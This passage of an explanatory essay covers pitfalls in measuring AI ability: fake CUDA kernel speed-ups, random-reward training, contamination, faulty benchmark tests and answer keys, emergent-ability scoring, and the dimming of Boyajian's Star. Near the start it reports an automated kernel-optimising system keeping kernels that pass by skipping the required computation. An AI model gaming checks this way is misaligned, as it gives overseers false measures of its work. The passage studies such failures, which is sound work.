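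Sakana's follow-up paper on the problem, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), reports that a new version of the system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average fell to 1.49 times when the researchers left out tasks with exploitable flaws. Some tasks had outputs so small that rounding error could hide a mistake, and others had outputs that hardly changed from one input to the next. Fake speed-ups on such tasks reached 50 to 120 times.

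So the system could speed up kernels, but by far less than its best results suggested. Those results were also the most likely to be fake. A system that generates many kernels and keeps the fastest will keep any that skip the required computation, because skipping it is faster than doing it.

### Random rewards that seemed to teach mathematics

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many problems, a checker rewards correct answers, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) assigned the rewards at random instead. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematical model from the Chinese company Alibaba, still improved by 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition-style problems, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. The researchers had expected little improvement, since random rewards carry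 no information about which answers are right.

Researchers have proposed at least three explanations, each at a different link of the chain.

Shao and colleagues found that the training method favours whatever the model already does often, because it limits how far one update can change the model. Qwen models often reason by writing code, even though they can't run it. Under random rewards, the share of answers containing code rose from 65 percent to over 90 percent, and the scores rose with it. Llama and OLMo, two other families of models, often gained nothing. Shao and colleagues did not regard the gains as real improvements in ability.

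Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected contamination. They showed each model the first 60 percent of a MATH-500 problem and let it continue:

| Model and benchmark | Rest of the problem reproduced exactly | Correct answer to the unfinished problem |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen, a newer benchmark | 0.0% | 2.0% |
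| Llama, the newer benchmark | 0.0% | 1.0% |

This test is a good way to distinguish memorization from mathematical skill or good guessing. Skill at mathematics does not enable a model to predict how someone else's question ends, and if Qwen were good at guessing, it should have guessed well on the newer benchmark too. Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, which could not have leaked into its earlier training data. Correct rewards still produced steady gains, but random rewards did not.

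There is strong evidence that Qwen had memorised much of MATH-500, but it is less clear that memory caused the whole gain. The new problems were long chains of arithmetic, a different sort of task from competition questions, so a habit such as writing code might help on one and not the other.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular reinforcement-learning papers with official figures or standardised tests of the same models. They found that most of the papers reported scores that were too low for the models before reinforcement learning. *Spurious Rewards* reported a starting score of about 49 percent for Qwen on MATH-500, while other evaluations put it near 64 percent. If the higher figure is right, random rewards raised Qwen's score only about six points above what it could already do, and most of the apparent learning was Qwen getting used to the test's format.

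A reader of *incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent llm*, a shorter version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, saw a gap in this argument. A better test set-up might also add 15 points to the trained model's score, which would leave the gain as large as before. Testing both models in the same set-up would settle this, but Chandak and colleagues said that, as far as they knew, the trained models had not been released. The reader thought the papers' evidence was insufficient, which is a weaker charge than saying their claims were wrong. Wu and colleagues offer some support for the critique, since they found that Qwen scored much higher before any training when they removed the standard chat formatting from its prompts.

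The dispute continues. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two saved stages of the same model on identical answers with identical random rewards, and the results still differed. Luck in which answers were rewarded therefore can't explain the difference. The remaining explanation is something about the model's earlier training, which could include contamination, habits such as writing code, or both.

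The baseline problem extends well beyond studies of random rewards. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) carefully re-evaluated recent work on mathematical reasoning and found that many of its optimistic conclusions did not hold up.

### SWE-bench Verified and its tests

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model has to write a fix, which counts as correct if it passes a set of automatic tests. For a year and a half, the benchmark was one of the main measures of progress in AI coding. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create it, announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop using the benchmark.

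OpenAI audited 138 problems that its models often failed and found that the tests for at least 59 percent of them rejected correct solutions. Some tests, for example, required a specific function name that did not appear in the problem. OpenAI also found that leading models had learned some of the problems and their fixes in training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported both findings in its September 2026 account of the benchmark.

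The 59 percent does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that models were failing. Even if every other problem was sound, about 16 percent of the 500 had faulty tests. A very good programmer who had never seen the answers would get stuck somewhere above 80 percent. A model that had memorized the published fix could supply the unmentioned function name and score higher. Near the top of the scale, a rise in the score could therefore come from memorization and look just like better programming.

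Wrong solutions can also pass the tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which an automated attacker looked for faulty fixes that would pass. It found one for 28.5 percent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it tried.

Their survey shows that different checkers tend to make different kinds of errors. Programs that compare a mathematical answer with a key almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject between 7 and 14 percent of right ones, often because of notation. A simple checker may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different numbers. Such programs reject more than 40 percent of right answers to general science questions. Software tests more often accept wrong answers, and so do language models used as judges, some of which have approved a response consisting of a single colon.

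A strict answer checker can create a false jump in ability as well as hide a real one. If the checker accepts only "0.5", a new model that writes "0.5" where the old one wrote "1/2" will score higher without being any better at mathematics.

### The collapse in "The Illusion of Thinking"

Doubtful claims of sudden failure deserve as much scrutiny as those of sudden success. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. They tested these models on four puzzles of adjustable difficulty, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

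The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy collapsed to zero. As the puzzles neared that size, the models also began to write shorter reasoning, even though they had plenty of their token allowance left. Many commentators took this as proof that the models could not really reason.

Alex Lawsen replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which named the AI model Claude Opus as a co-author. It blamed the models' failures on two faults in the test. The first was the length of the answers. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to write out every one. At roughly ten tokens a move, the 32,767 moves for 15 disks take over 300,000 tokens, and the models had a limit of about 64,000. The models did well even at 15 disks when asked for a short program that would print the moves.

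The second fault was in another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but Apple's researchers counted these cases as failures.

Lawsen later explained that the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes of its own. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, conceded that the length limit was a fair point but noted that the models already failed at eight disks. Solving the eight-disk puzzle takes only 255 moves, or about 2,500 tokens, which is far below the limit.

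Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran the puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) to try to settle the matter. When the river crossings were solvable, the models managed more than 100 pairs. They still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could work through it a few moves at a time.

Both sides were partly right. The collapse on the impossible puzzles had nothing to do with reasoning, and the length limit guaranteed failure on the tallest towers. The trouble at eight disks was real. However, the scoring may have made it look more sudden than it was, because a single wrong move meant a score of zero.

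### When the answer key is wrong

Errors in an answer key matter more as models improve. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 research calculations in theoretical physics. The problems were unpublished, so their answers could not have been in the training data. The model got 49 right, but the first marking had credited it with fewer. In several cases the human solution was wrong, and the model's answer led the researchers to the mistake.

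This happens more with strong models. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of the answers in a key are wrong. If a model gets half its answers wrong, errors in the key cause only about 5 percent of the disagreements between the two. If the model gets 2 percent wrong, errors in the key cause about 70 percent of them. A tester who treats every disagreement as the model's mistake will nearly always be right about the first model but usually wrong about the second.

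Rechecking only the answers marked wrong can raise a score but never lower it. This probably matters little in open-ended calculations, where a wrong answer from the model is unlikely to match an error in the key by chance. It matters more in multiple-choice tests, where such a match could easily happen.

### Who found the CRISPR-like enzyme?

Sometimes a result is undisputed, but it is unclear how much of it came from the model. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. The new system resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. In early October its function was still unknown.

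Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN reported the dispute in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than the company suggested.

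According to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) in The New York Times, Anthropic answered that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team has no access to them. If so, the Copenhagen work could not have reached the agents by either of these obvious routes. Two groups looking for similar things in similar data may also have found the same system independently.

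That answer deals with a leak but not with Mestre's other suggestion, that people may have steered the search. People can steer a search by choosing the database, describing what an interesting enzyme would look like, or picking one promising result out of hundreds, and any of these could account for much of the discovery. The agents' full instructions and logs would show how much of this happened. A stronger test would be to repeat the search with only a general instruction, using a model whose training ended before the Copenhagen team first shared its work.

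## A missing measurement: the dimming of Boyajian's Star

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute over the enzyme because they have not seen the agents' instructions and logs. Astronomers had a similar gap in their evidence about Boyajian's Star, also known as KIC 8462852 or Tabby's Star. NASA's Kepler space telescope measured the star's strange dips in brightness very precisely, but it did not measure their colour, which could have distinguished a solid object from a cloud of fine dust. Astronomers first obtained that measurement in 2017.

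### What Kepler recorded

Kepler monitored more than 150,000 stars from May 2009 to May 2013, usually taking a reading every 30 minutes. Its main purpose was to find planets, which dim a star each time they pass in front of it. The dips from these transits are shallow and symmetrical, and they repeat once per orbit. A planet the size of Jupiter would block less than half a percent of the light from Boyajian's Star.

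Software searched the data for transits, and volunteers in a project called Planet Hunters also checked it by eye. They marked KIC 8462852 as "bizarre" in the first few months, when it dimmed by 0.5 percent for four days. *Planet Hunters X. KIC 8462852* (Boyajian, LaCourse and colleagues, 2015) lists ten separate dips. Six were no deeper than 0.5 percent, but one near day 800 of the mission reached about 15 percent, and a cluster of overlapping dips after day 1500 reached 22 percent. The day-800 dip deepened for almost a week and then ended within a couple of days. The dips did not repeat at regular intervals, and there were none for more than 95 percent of the four years.

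To block 22 percent of the light, a round, opaque object would have to be nearly half as wide as the star, or about seven times as wide as Jupiter. No planet is close to that size. The star itself looked ordinary, somewhat hotter and larger than the Sun.

Boyajian and colleagues considered a range of explanations, most of which did not fit the data well. The table lists the main ones, with objections from their paper and later work.

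| Explanation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| A fault in Kepler or its software | The team checked and found none, and telescopes on the ground recorded new dips in 2017 |
| A change in the star itself | Astronomers knew of no process that could dim a star of this type so fast |
| A dusty disc around a young star | The star shows no signs of youth, and no extra infrared light from warm dust |
| A collision in an asteroid belt | This should also have left warm dust |
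| A collision between planets | Kepler would have been very lucky to catch one |
| Comets or rocky fragments from one broken-up body | The body must somehow have got onto a very elongated orbit |

They judged the last explanation the most consistent with the data. The original body would have been more than 100 km across.

### How the megastructures got in

*The Ĝ Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. IV* (Wright, Cartier and colleagues, 2015) appeared in October 2015, soon after the first paper. It covers how astronomers could recognise a huge artificial structure passing in front of a star, and lists ten ways its outline, orbit or transparency might differ from a planet's, along with natural causes that could produce the same signs. Wright and colleagues concluded that natural explanations worked for some other objects with odd transits and that the alien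 hypothesis was "not warranted" for them, but they described the light curve of KIC 8462852, a graph of its brightness over time, as "consistent with a 'swarm' of megastructures".

That is a weak claim because a swarm can have any number of pieces of any size and could therefore fit almost any irregular set of dips. A hypothesis that allows so many patterns must assign each a low probability, so by Bayes' rule it gains little support when one is observed. A family of comets could fit nearly as many patterns, but comets are known to exist, which gives that explanation much better prior odds.

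The press made the claim stronger. In January 2016, ScienceBlogs' *Have Astronomers Found Alien Megastructures After All?* said that Wright had made headlines "by claiming" that the star might have alien megastructures around it, although the post's own answer was "probably not". According to *Astronomical Anomalies* (2023), hundreds of newspapers, blogs, podcasts and documentaries exaggerated the idea and hardly mentioned dust. It adds that astronomers had known since the 1940s that clouds of dust make some young stars vary unpredictably. Boyajian's Star is not young, so this precedent is less helpful than it sounds.

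### Why Kepler could not tell dust from a solid object

A *discriminating test* is a measurement for which rival explanations predict different results. To design one for Boyajian's Star, astronomers had to work out how an opaque object and a cloud of dust would each affect the star's light.

An opaque object blocks every colour of light equally. If it covers a tenth of the star's disc, the star loses about a tenth of both its blue and its red light. The two fractions differ slightly because the disc is a little darker towards the edge, and this effect is stronger in blue. Dust grains smaller than the wavelength of the light block blue more than red, which is why the Sun looks red through smoke.

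Kepler recorded all this light in a single wide band. A 22 percent dip could mean that something opaque had covered 22 percent of the star's disc, or that a thin haze had covered all of it and removed 22 percent of the light. Recording more dips in the same way would not have shown which was true, much as OPERA could not find a fault in its clock by repeating the measurement with the same clock.

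A dip that was deeper in blue would have counted heavily against an opaque object. But a dip of equal depth in every colour would not have shown that there was one, because dust grains much larger than the wavelength also block all colours about equally.

Astronomers could not split Kepler's recorded light into colours, so they had to wait for the star to dim again. They did not get a second chance with 'Oumuamua. By contrast, researchers who study a claimed jump in an AI model's ability can often re-score the same outputs under several metrics.

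### A dip in several colours

Nobody organised regular monitoring of the star between May 2013 and October 2015. Publicity then helped a crowdfunding campaign attract 1,762 contributors, whose money paid for observations with the small telescopes of Las Cumbres Observatory. On 18 May 2017, its stations in the Canary Islands and Hawaii recorded a drop in brightness. A third observatory detected it too, and the team immediately alerted astronomers elsewhere. The dip, which they named Elsie, lasted about five days.

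Boyajian, Alonso and colleagues (2018), in *The First Post-Kepler Brightness Dips of KIC 8462852*, compared Elsie's depth through a blue filter and a near-infrared one. They fitted a single ratio to the whole dip and included ten days of data from before it began, so that they had a firm starting level for each telescope. At its deepest, Elsie removed 2.5 percent of the star's blue light. The last column below shows how much near-infrared light should have gone missing at that moment:

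| | Blue depth divided by near-infrared depth | Near-infrared depth when the blue depth is 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted for an opaque object | About 1.1 | 2.3% |
| Predicted for a cooler patch on the star | 1.65 to 1.86 | 1.3% to 1.5% |
| Measured | 1.94 ± 0.06 | 1.3% |

An opaque object would produce a fixed ratio, and the measured ratio differs from it by 14 times the measurement error. Dust fits the measurement, but the fit supports dust less strongly than this gap might suggest, because the ratio predicted for dust depends on grain size and the team could choose a size to match. Silicate grains would need a radius of about 0.1 to 0.2 micrometres, and ice grains a radius of 0.2 to 0.3 micrometres.

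After OPERA, a 14-sigma result should not convince anyone without an independent check. Calvin Observatory in Michigan measured the ratio of the dimming's depth in red light to its depth in near-infrared as 1.29, compared with 1.31 from the Las Cumbres telescopes. A team led by Hans Deeg, using five bands, also found that the depth depended on colour. Only Peter Foukal disagreed, after analysing the same data on the Elsie dip and getting a ratio closer to 1.

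The colours did not show whether dust or the star itself caused the dimming. If part of the star's surface had cooled for a few days, the star would also have lost more blue light than red. One model of such cooling predicts a ratio of 1.86, only 1.3 sigma from the measured value. Boyajian and colleagues found some tension between cooling and their data but did not exclude it. A test can therefore distinguish very well between two explanations and still be nearly useless for another pair.

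Astronomers measured the 2017 dips in colour, but they have no colour measurements of the Kepler dips that made the star famous. Elsie was about a tenth as deep as Kepler's deepest dip, which reached 22 percent, and some of Kepler's dips changed up to ten times faster than any in 2017, perhaps because the material was thicker. However, a dip in August 2017 closely matched one of Kepler's in depth, shape and duration. An opaque object could have caused the 22 percent dip only if the star had two unrelated causes of irregular dimming, so astronomers reasonably treat the matter as settled.

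Radio searches add little evidence. The Allen Telescope Array in California observed the star in July and August 2017 and found no artificial signals, but it could have detected only signals at least 200 times stronger than those of the Arecibo planetary radar, then the most powerful on Earth.

### The photographic plates

The star may also have been fading slowly for much longer. Schaefer (2016), in *KIC 8462852 Faded at an Average Rate of 0.165+-0.013 Magnitudes Per Century*, measured its brightness on photographic plates taken between 1890 and 1989. That rate is a loss of about 14 percent of the star's brightness per century. A single family of comets could not easily cause dimming that lasted so long.

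Michael Hippke and colleagues called the trend spurious. Observatories changed their telescopes, plates and methods over the century, and Hippke's team argued that the resulting shifts in calibration could make a steady star appear to fade by about this much. The trend is nearly 13 times Schaefer's stated error, but that does not rule out their explanation, because a drift in calibration is a systematic error.

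More recent fading is much better established. Benjamin Montet and Joshua Simon found in Kepler's full images that the star dimmed by about 0.3 percent a year for three years and then by 2.5 percent in six months. None of about 550 comparison stars faded as much. A camera fault should have affected many of those stars too, so they provide a check that Schaefer's original result from the plates lacked. In *Where Is the Flux Going?* (2017), Simon and colleagues also found fading in ground-based survey data, with possible signs of a repeating pattern.

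Kepler's measurements do not confirm the century-long trend. The star faded about five times faster during the Kepler observations than Schaefer's average rate, and at that faster rate it would have lost roughly half its light in a hundred years. The fading must therefore speed up, slow down or reverse at times, so a few recent years are weak evidence of what happened before 1989.

Astronomers also applied the colour test to the slow fading. *Extinction and the Dimming of KIC 8462852* (Meng et al., 2017) reports observations of the star from October 2015 to December 2016 by two space telescopes, Swift and Spitzer, and an observatory in Belgium. The star faded by about 2 percent a year in Swift's ultraviolet and visible bands, but by only 0.5 percent a year in Spitzer's infrared bands. The Swift figure has an error of nearly 1 percent a year, so the difference is weak evidence by itself, but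 the Belgian data also showed more fading in blue than in red.

The long-term fading varied less with colour than the Elsie dip did, which suggests larger dust grains. The dust that caused both could still have come from one source. Starlight pushes the smallest grains out of the system soon after they form, so they would cause only brief dips. Larger grains would stay in orbit, spread out and dim the star for years.

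### Where the dust comes from

Such small grains do not last, so something near the star must have produced them recently. The leading candidate is still a family of comets or rocky fragments. These bodies would need extremely elongated orbits to pass as close to the star as the data imply. *The Eccentric Kozai-Lidov Mechanism as the Cause of Exocomet Transits* (2023) proposes that the gravity of another body, on a steeply tilted orbit, gradually stretched their orbits.

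There may now be a suitable body. *Evidence for a giant companion orbiting Tabby's star* (Madurga-Favieres, Strøm and colleagues, 2026) reports a transit from September 2019 in data from TESS, a later NASA telescope. The transit was smooth and symmetrical, lasted about 21 hours and blocked 1.1 percent of the star's light. Models of passing comets fitted it badly or needed unrealistic values. The team also looked for a wobble in the star's motion and estimated from it that the object has 9.4 times Jupiter's mass, but this detection is only 2.3 sigma. The case for a giant planet or a brown dwarf (a small failed star) therefore rests mostly on a single transit.

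The object's size is also anomalous. Its apparent radius is 1.7 times Jupiter's, 60 to 70 percent larger than expected for a cool planet of its mass. Zhu and Liu (2026), in *The anomalously large transiting planet around Boyajian's star*, suggest that it is a planet of normal size with a wide ring of debris. Adding the ring improves the fit, but hardly by more than expected from the extra adjustable parameters, and the improvement depends on a small feature in the light curve that a spot on the star could also have caused. Their main argument for the ring is that the radius is hard to explain without one.

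Socas-Navarro (2026), in *Revisiting orbital recurrence in the dimmings of Boyajian's star (KIC 8462852)*, proposes a different history, in which a large body broke up shortly before the day-800 dip and its fragments have returned about every 780 days, spreading out as they go. This would explain why the later dips were more scattered. The timing of the dips is 45 times more probable under this hypothesis than if they came at random. That figure depends on which return Socas-Navarro assigned each group of dips to, and on the comparison with random timing. It could be quite different if unrelated dips tend to come in clusters. The body would also have to have broken up only about ten days before Kepler recorded the first big dip, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

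Forecasts have had mixed success. Boyajian's team noted in its first paper that if a collision between planets had caused the two largest dips, the next should come in May 2017, which is when Elsie appeared. But the same reasoning implied a dip in April 2015, when nobody was watching, and it did not explain the smaller dips in between. Another model, in which a swarm of asteroids shares a ringed planet's orbit, predicted asteroid passages in 2021 and a transit in 2023. Zhu and Liu point out that no one has reported either.

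The two accounts from 2026 disagree about the object's orbit, which makes them easier to test. Socas-Navarro thinks the object in the 2019 transit is the largest surviving piece of the broken body, with a period near 780 days. Madurga-Favieres and colleagues put the period at 1,030 days or more. They had also checked brightness data from the days when a 776-day orbit should have brought the object back in front of the star, and found no transit. Their most likely period implied a transit between 18 and 23 October 2026, and two other possible periods imply one in mid-January 2027 or around 1 March.

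## How a scoring rule can turn steady improvement into a jump

Rescoring the same answers by a different rule can help explain a jump in a language model's score, much as the colour test helped explain the dimming of Boyajian's Star. If the original rule caused the jump, a rule that gives partial credit should show steady improvement instead. Three researchers at Stanford tried this in 2023 on abilities that others had called emergent, and the argument they started is still going.

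### The claim of 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected examples of emergent abilities, which larger models have and smaller ones lack, from five families of models built by OpenAI, Google and DeepMind. In each example, scores stayed near the level of guessing as models grew, then rose steeply.

| Task | Still near guessing | First clear success | Training computation (operations) |
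|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction, two-digit multiplication | GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights | GPT-3 with 13 billion | 2 × 10²² |
| The same arithmetic | Smaller LaMDA models | LaMDA with 68 billion | 10²³ |
| Truthful answers to questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher with 7.1 billion | Gopher with 280 billion | 5 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context: does a word mean the same in two sentences? | GPT-3 with 175 billion, Chinchilla with 70 billion | PaLM with 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

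Experts had already misread a result on the Word in Context benchmark. When GPT-3 failed at it, the model's developers suspected the cause was that GPT-3 reads text in only one direction, and they suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both. PaLM also reads in only one direction, but it succeeded with about eight times as much training computation.

Wei and colleagues themselves warned that exact match "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence", and they checked six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. On all six, as size increased among Google's smaller LaMDA models, the loss on the correct answers fell, meaning the models gave those answers more probability, even though their scores stayed flat. In the three multiple-choice tasks, the models also gave more probability to the wrong options, and scores rose only at the size where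 the right option began to pull ahead of the wrong ones.

They still thought that scoring was at best part of the explanation. Many of the jumps came in classification tasks, where the model only picks an option, so it has no long answer to get wrong. On three tasks with written answers, scores still jumped at the same model size under metrics that gave partial credit.

### How exact match steepens a curve

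Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the warning about exact match into a mathematical argument. It starts from the observation that loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow, often as a power law. For a model with *N* weights,

loss(*N*) = (*N*/*c*)^α

where *c* is a positive constant and α is negative, so each doubling of the model's size cuts the loss by the same fraction. Since loss is a negative logarithm, the model gives the correct token a probability of

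*p* = exp(−loss)

Now suppose that an answer is *L* tokens long and that the model's errors on different tokens are independent. The chance of getting the whole answer right is then

exact match ≈ *p*^*L* = exp(−*L* × loss)

The table shows what this does to a model that is getting steadily better at each token:

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 20 tokens | Average number of wrong tokens out of 5 |
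|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 3% | 0.0001% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 17% | 0.08% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 59% | 12% | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 77% | 36% | 0.25 |

Every time the loss halves, the exact-match score rises to the square root of its previous value. A family of models that starts at 0.1 percent would go to 3, 18, 42 and 65 percent in four equal steps on the usual graph, which plots scale logarithmically. The same formula with the same constants produces every step, including the middle ones that look like a breakthrough.

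The last column of the table approximates *token edit distance*, the number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct the answer. This distance is roughly *L*(1 − *p*), so it falls linearly as *p* rises and shows no such acceleration.

Multiple-choice scoring distorts results in a different way. The usual metric gives 1 if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. Suppose a question has two options, and four models of increasing size give the right one probabilities of 0.40, 0.45, 0.49 and 0.51. Their scores are 0, 0, 0 and 1. For two options, the *Brier score* is the square of the gap between 1 and the probability of the right one, so lower is better. The four models' Brier scores are 0.36, 0.30, 0.26 and 0.24.

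A whole benchmark jumps for this reason only if many of its questions cross the halfway line at about the same model size. Otherwise, the average rises gradually. The metric does not explain why the questions would cross together, so the argument is weaker for multiple choice than for long answers.

The formula for exact match also has a weakness, since it assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they are not really independent. A model that fails to carry a one in a sum may get two digits wrong together. In the extreme case where a model gets either every token right or every token wrong, exact match equals the per-token accuracy *p*, and the curve does not steepen.

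The formula predicts one of the best-known jumps surprisingly well. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), reports that GPT-3's accuracy at three-digit addition was 1 percent with 6.7 billion weights (which the survey rounds to 6), 8 percent with 13 billion and 80 percent with 175 billion. The first two scores are enough to fix the formula's constants, and the formula then predicts 79 percent for the largest model. A straight line through the same two points on the usual graph predicts only about 35 percent.

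The close match is partly luck. The first score is rounded, and any true value between 0.5 and 1.5 percent would give a forecast between 71 and 87 percent. The calculation was also made in hindsight, on one task. But it means that a rise from 8 to 80 percent can happen without any change in how the models were improving.

### When a low score becomes zero

The formula never gives a score of exactly zero, yet many of the published curves lie flat along the bottom of the graph. Small tests can explain some of this. A model that answers one question in 1,000 correctly has a 90 percent chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, but would get about ten right on a test of 10,000. Schaeffer and colleagues describe this in terms of *resolution*, the smallest difference that an instrument can detect, which for a test is one divided by the number of questions. One of the six BIG-Bench tasks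 that Wei and colleagues examined had only 32 questions, so its score could move only in steps of about three percentage points.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured success rates at a finer resolution without writing new questions. They had a model answer the same question until it succeeded, up to 100,000 times. One success in 20,000 attempts gives an estimated success rate of 0.005 percent, where an ordinary test would almost certainly show zero. Small models had tiny success rates that rose steadily with size, including on one of the tasks on Wei's list of emergent abilities, in which the model names a film from a string of emoji.

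Hu and colleagues used these rates to forecast how well a model with 2.4 billion weights would write short programs. Their best method predicted 5.987 percent, and the true figure was 5.990 percent. This accuracy is less impressive because the largest model used to make the forecast already had 1.5 billion weights. The same method overestimated the score on the emoji task by 19 percent. It also cannot help with multiple-choice tests, where models can get many answers right by guessing.

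On at least five of eight further tasks, success rates rose faster and faster compared with the formula. Hu and colleagues proved that a chain of steps, each improving according to the formula, would produce the opposite pattern because the hardest step eventually limits the success rate of the whole chain. Compounding steps therefore cannot explain every steep curve.

### Three tests of the argument

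Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on arithmetic. They used the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered the public, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion weights. They showed each model two worked examples, then asked it to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they scored by exact match, which gives credit only for a fully correct answer, performance jumped with model size for answers of four or five digits. When they scored the same answers by token edit distance, which counts the tokens that must be changed to correct an answer, performance improved steadily with size.

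They then generated more questions and found that even the smallest model got some answers completely right, more often than expected by chance. Exact-match accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers grew longer, as *p*^*L* implies.

Four models are not many for judging whether a curve is smooth, especially when the last two differ 26-fold in size. Berti and colleagues add that some of the edit-distance curves are visibly irregular. They also object to the logarithmic vertical axis on the graph of the larger tests. On that axis, a climb from 10 to 100 percent is only as tall as one from 0.1 to 1 percent, so a large jump can look like part of a gentle slope. This is a fair objection to calling the improvement gradual, but it does not affect the finding that the small models' true scores were above zero.

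For the second test, the researchers used published BIG-Bench results because they could not query most of the other models with claimed emergent abilities. They reasoned that an ability that really appears suddenly should do so under any reasonable metric. Only 4 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any of the jumps that Wei had marked by hand in an earlier list, and more than 92 percent of those jumps appeared under two metrics, exact match and the usual multiple-choice score.

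To interpret the 92 percent, we need to know how often testers used those two metrics. If the two metrics accounted for nine-tenths of all BIG-Bench scores, about nine-tenths of the jumps would fall under them even if the choice of metric had no effect. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that BIG-Bench often scores one task by several metrics, so jumps could have appeared under the others.

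They also searched for jumps automatically, using a score that divides a curve's whole range by its typical step. With a cut-off of 100, at most 5 of the 39 metrics showed possible jumps. Berti and colleagues consider that cut-off far too strict. Four models with results of 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent would score only 8.5, even though most people would call the last step a jump. This objection doesn't affect the 92 percent figure, because that came from Wei's list.

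For LaMDA, whose outputs were available, the researchers replaced the multiple-choice score with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. This is direct evidence, but Berti and colleagues count only three tasks, one of which did not look emergent even under the original metric.

For the third test, the researchers set out to create jumps in models that process images, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted only the images whose error was below a fixed cut-off, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Networks that recognise handwritten characters produced similar curves when the researchers gave credit only if a network identified every character in a set.

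This shows that a metric can produce a jump without any sudden change in the model, but it cannot show that a metric produced any particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that nothing in their paper should be taken as claiming that large language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### Is partial credit worth anything?

Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper, accepted that some jumps become smooth under another metric but denied that this made them unimportant. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei gives the example of asking ChatGPT for 15 + 23, where the user wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit is little help in judging whether the model can add, and the amount of credit would be arbitrary.

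Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* makes the opposing case with a similar sum, 100 + 278, for which 376 seems a much better answer than −9.34. But token edit distance does not really capture that intuition. Berti and colleagues point out that a model that answers 2724 for 4237 + 5487 gets only one digit wrong but misses the true answer, 9724, by 7,000.

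Partial credit can help predict whether a model will soon be able to do a task, even when it is a poor measure of whether the model can do it now. Wei agreed that a smooth metric would be very valuable if researchers could use it to predict exact match in larger models, but had seen no substantial evidence that they could. Researchers have since tried several ways of making such predictions.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) modeled accuracy directly, without a substitute metric, in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They trained models with up to 17 billion weights and found that the negative logarithm of accuracy, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, followed a power law in training computation on 12 benchmarks. The formula for exact match has the same form. Their forecasts for models trained with up to 6.7 times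 more computation were off by an average of two percentage points.

However, they fitted their curves only to models that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. The method can therefore forecast how fast a score will rise once it is clearly above chance, but not when a flat score will start to rise, which is what matters for a new ability.

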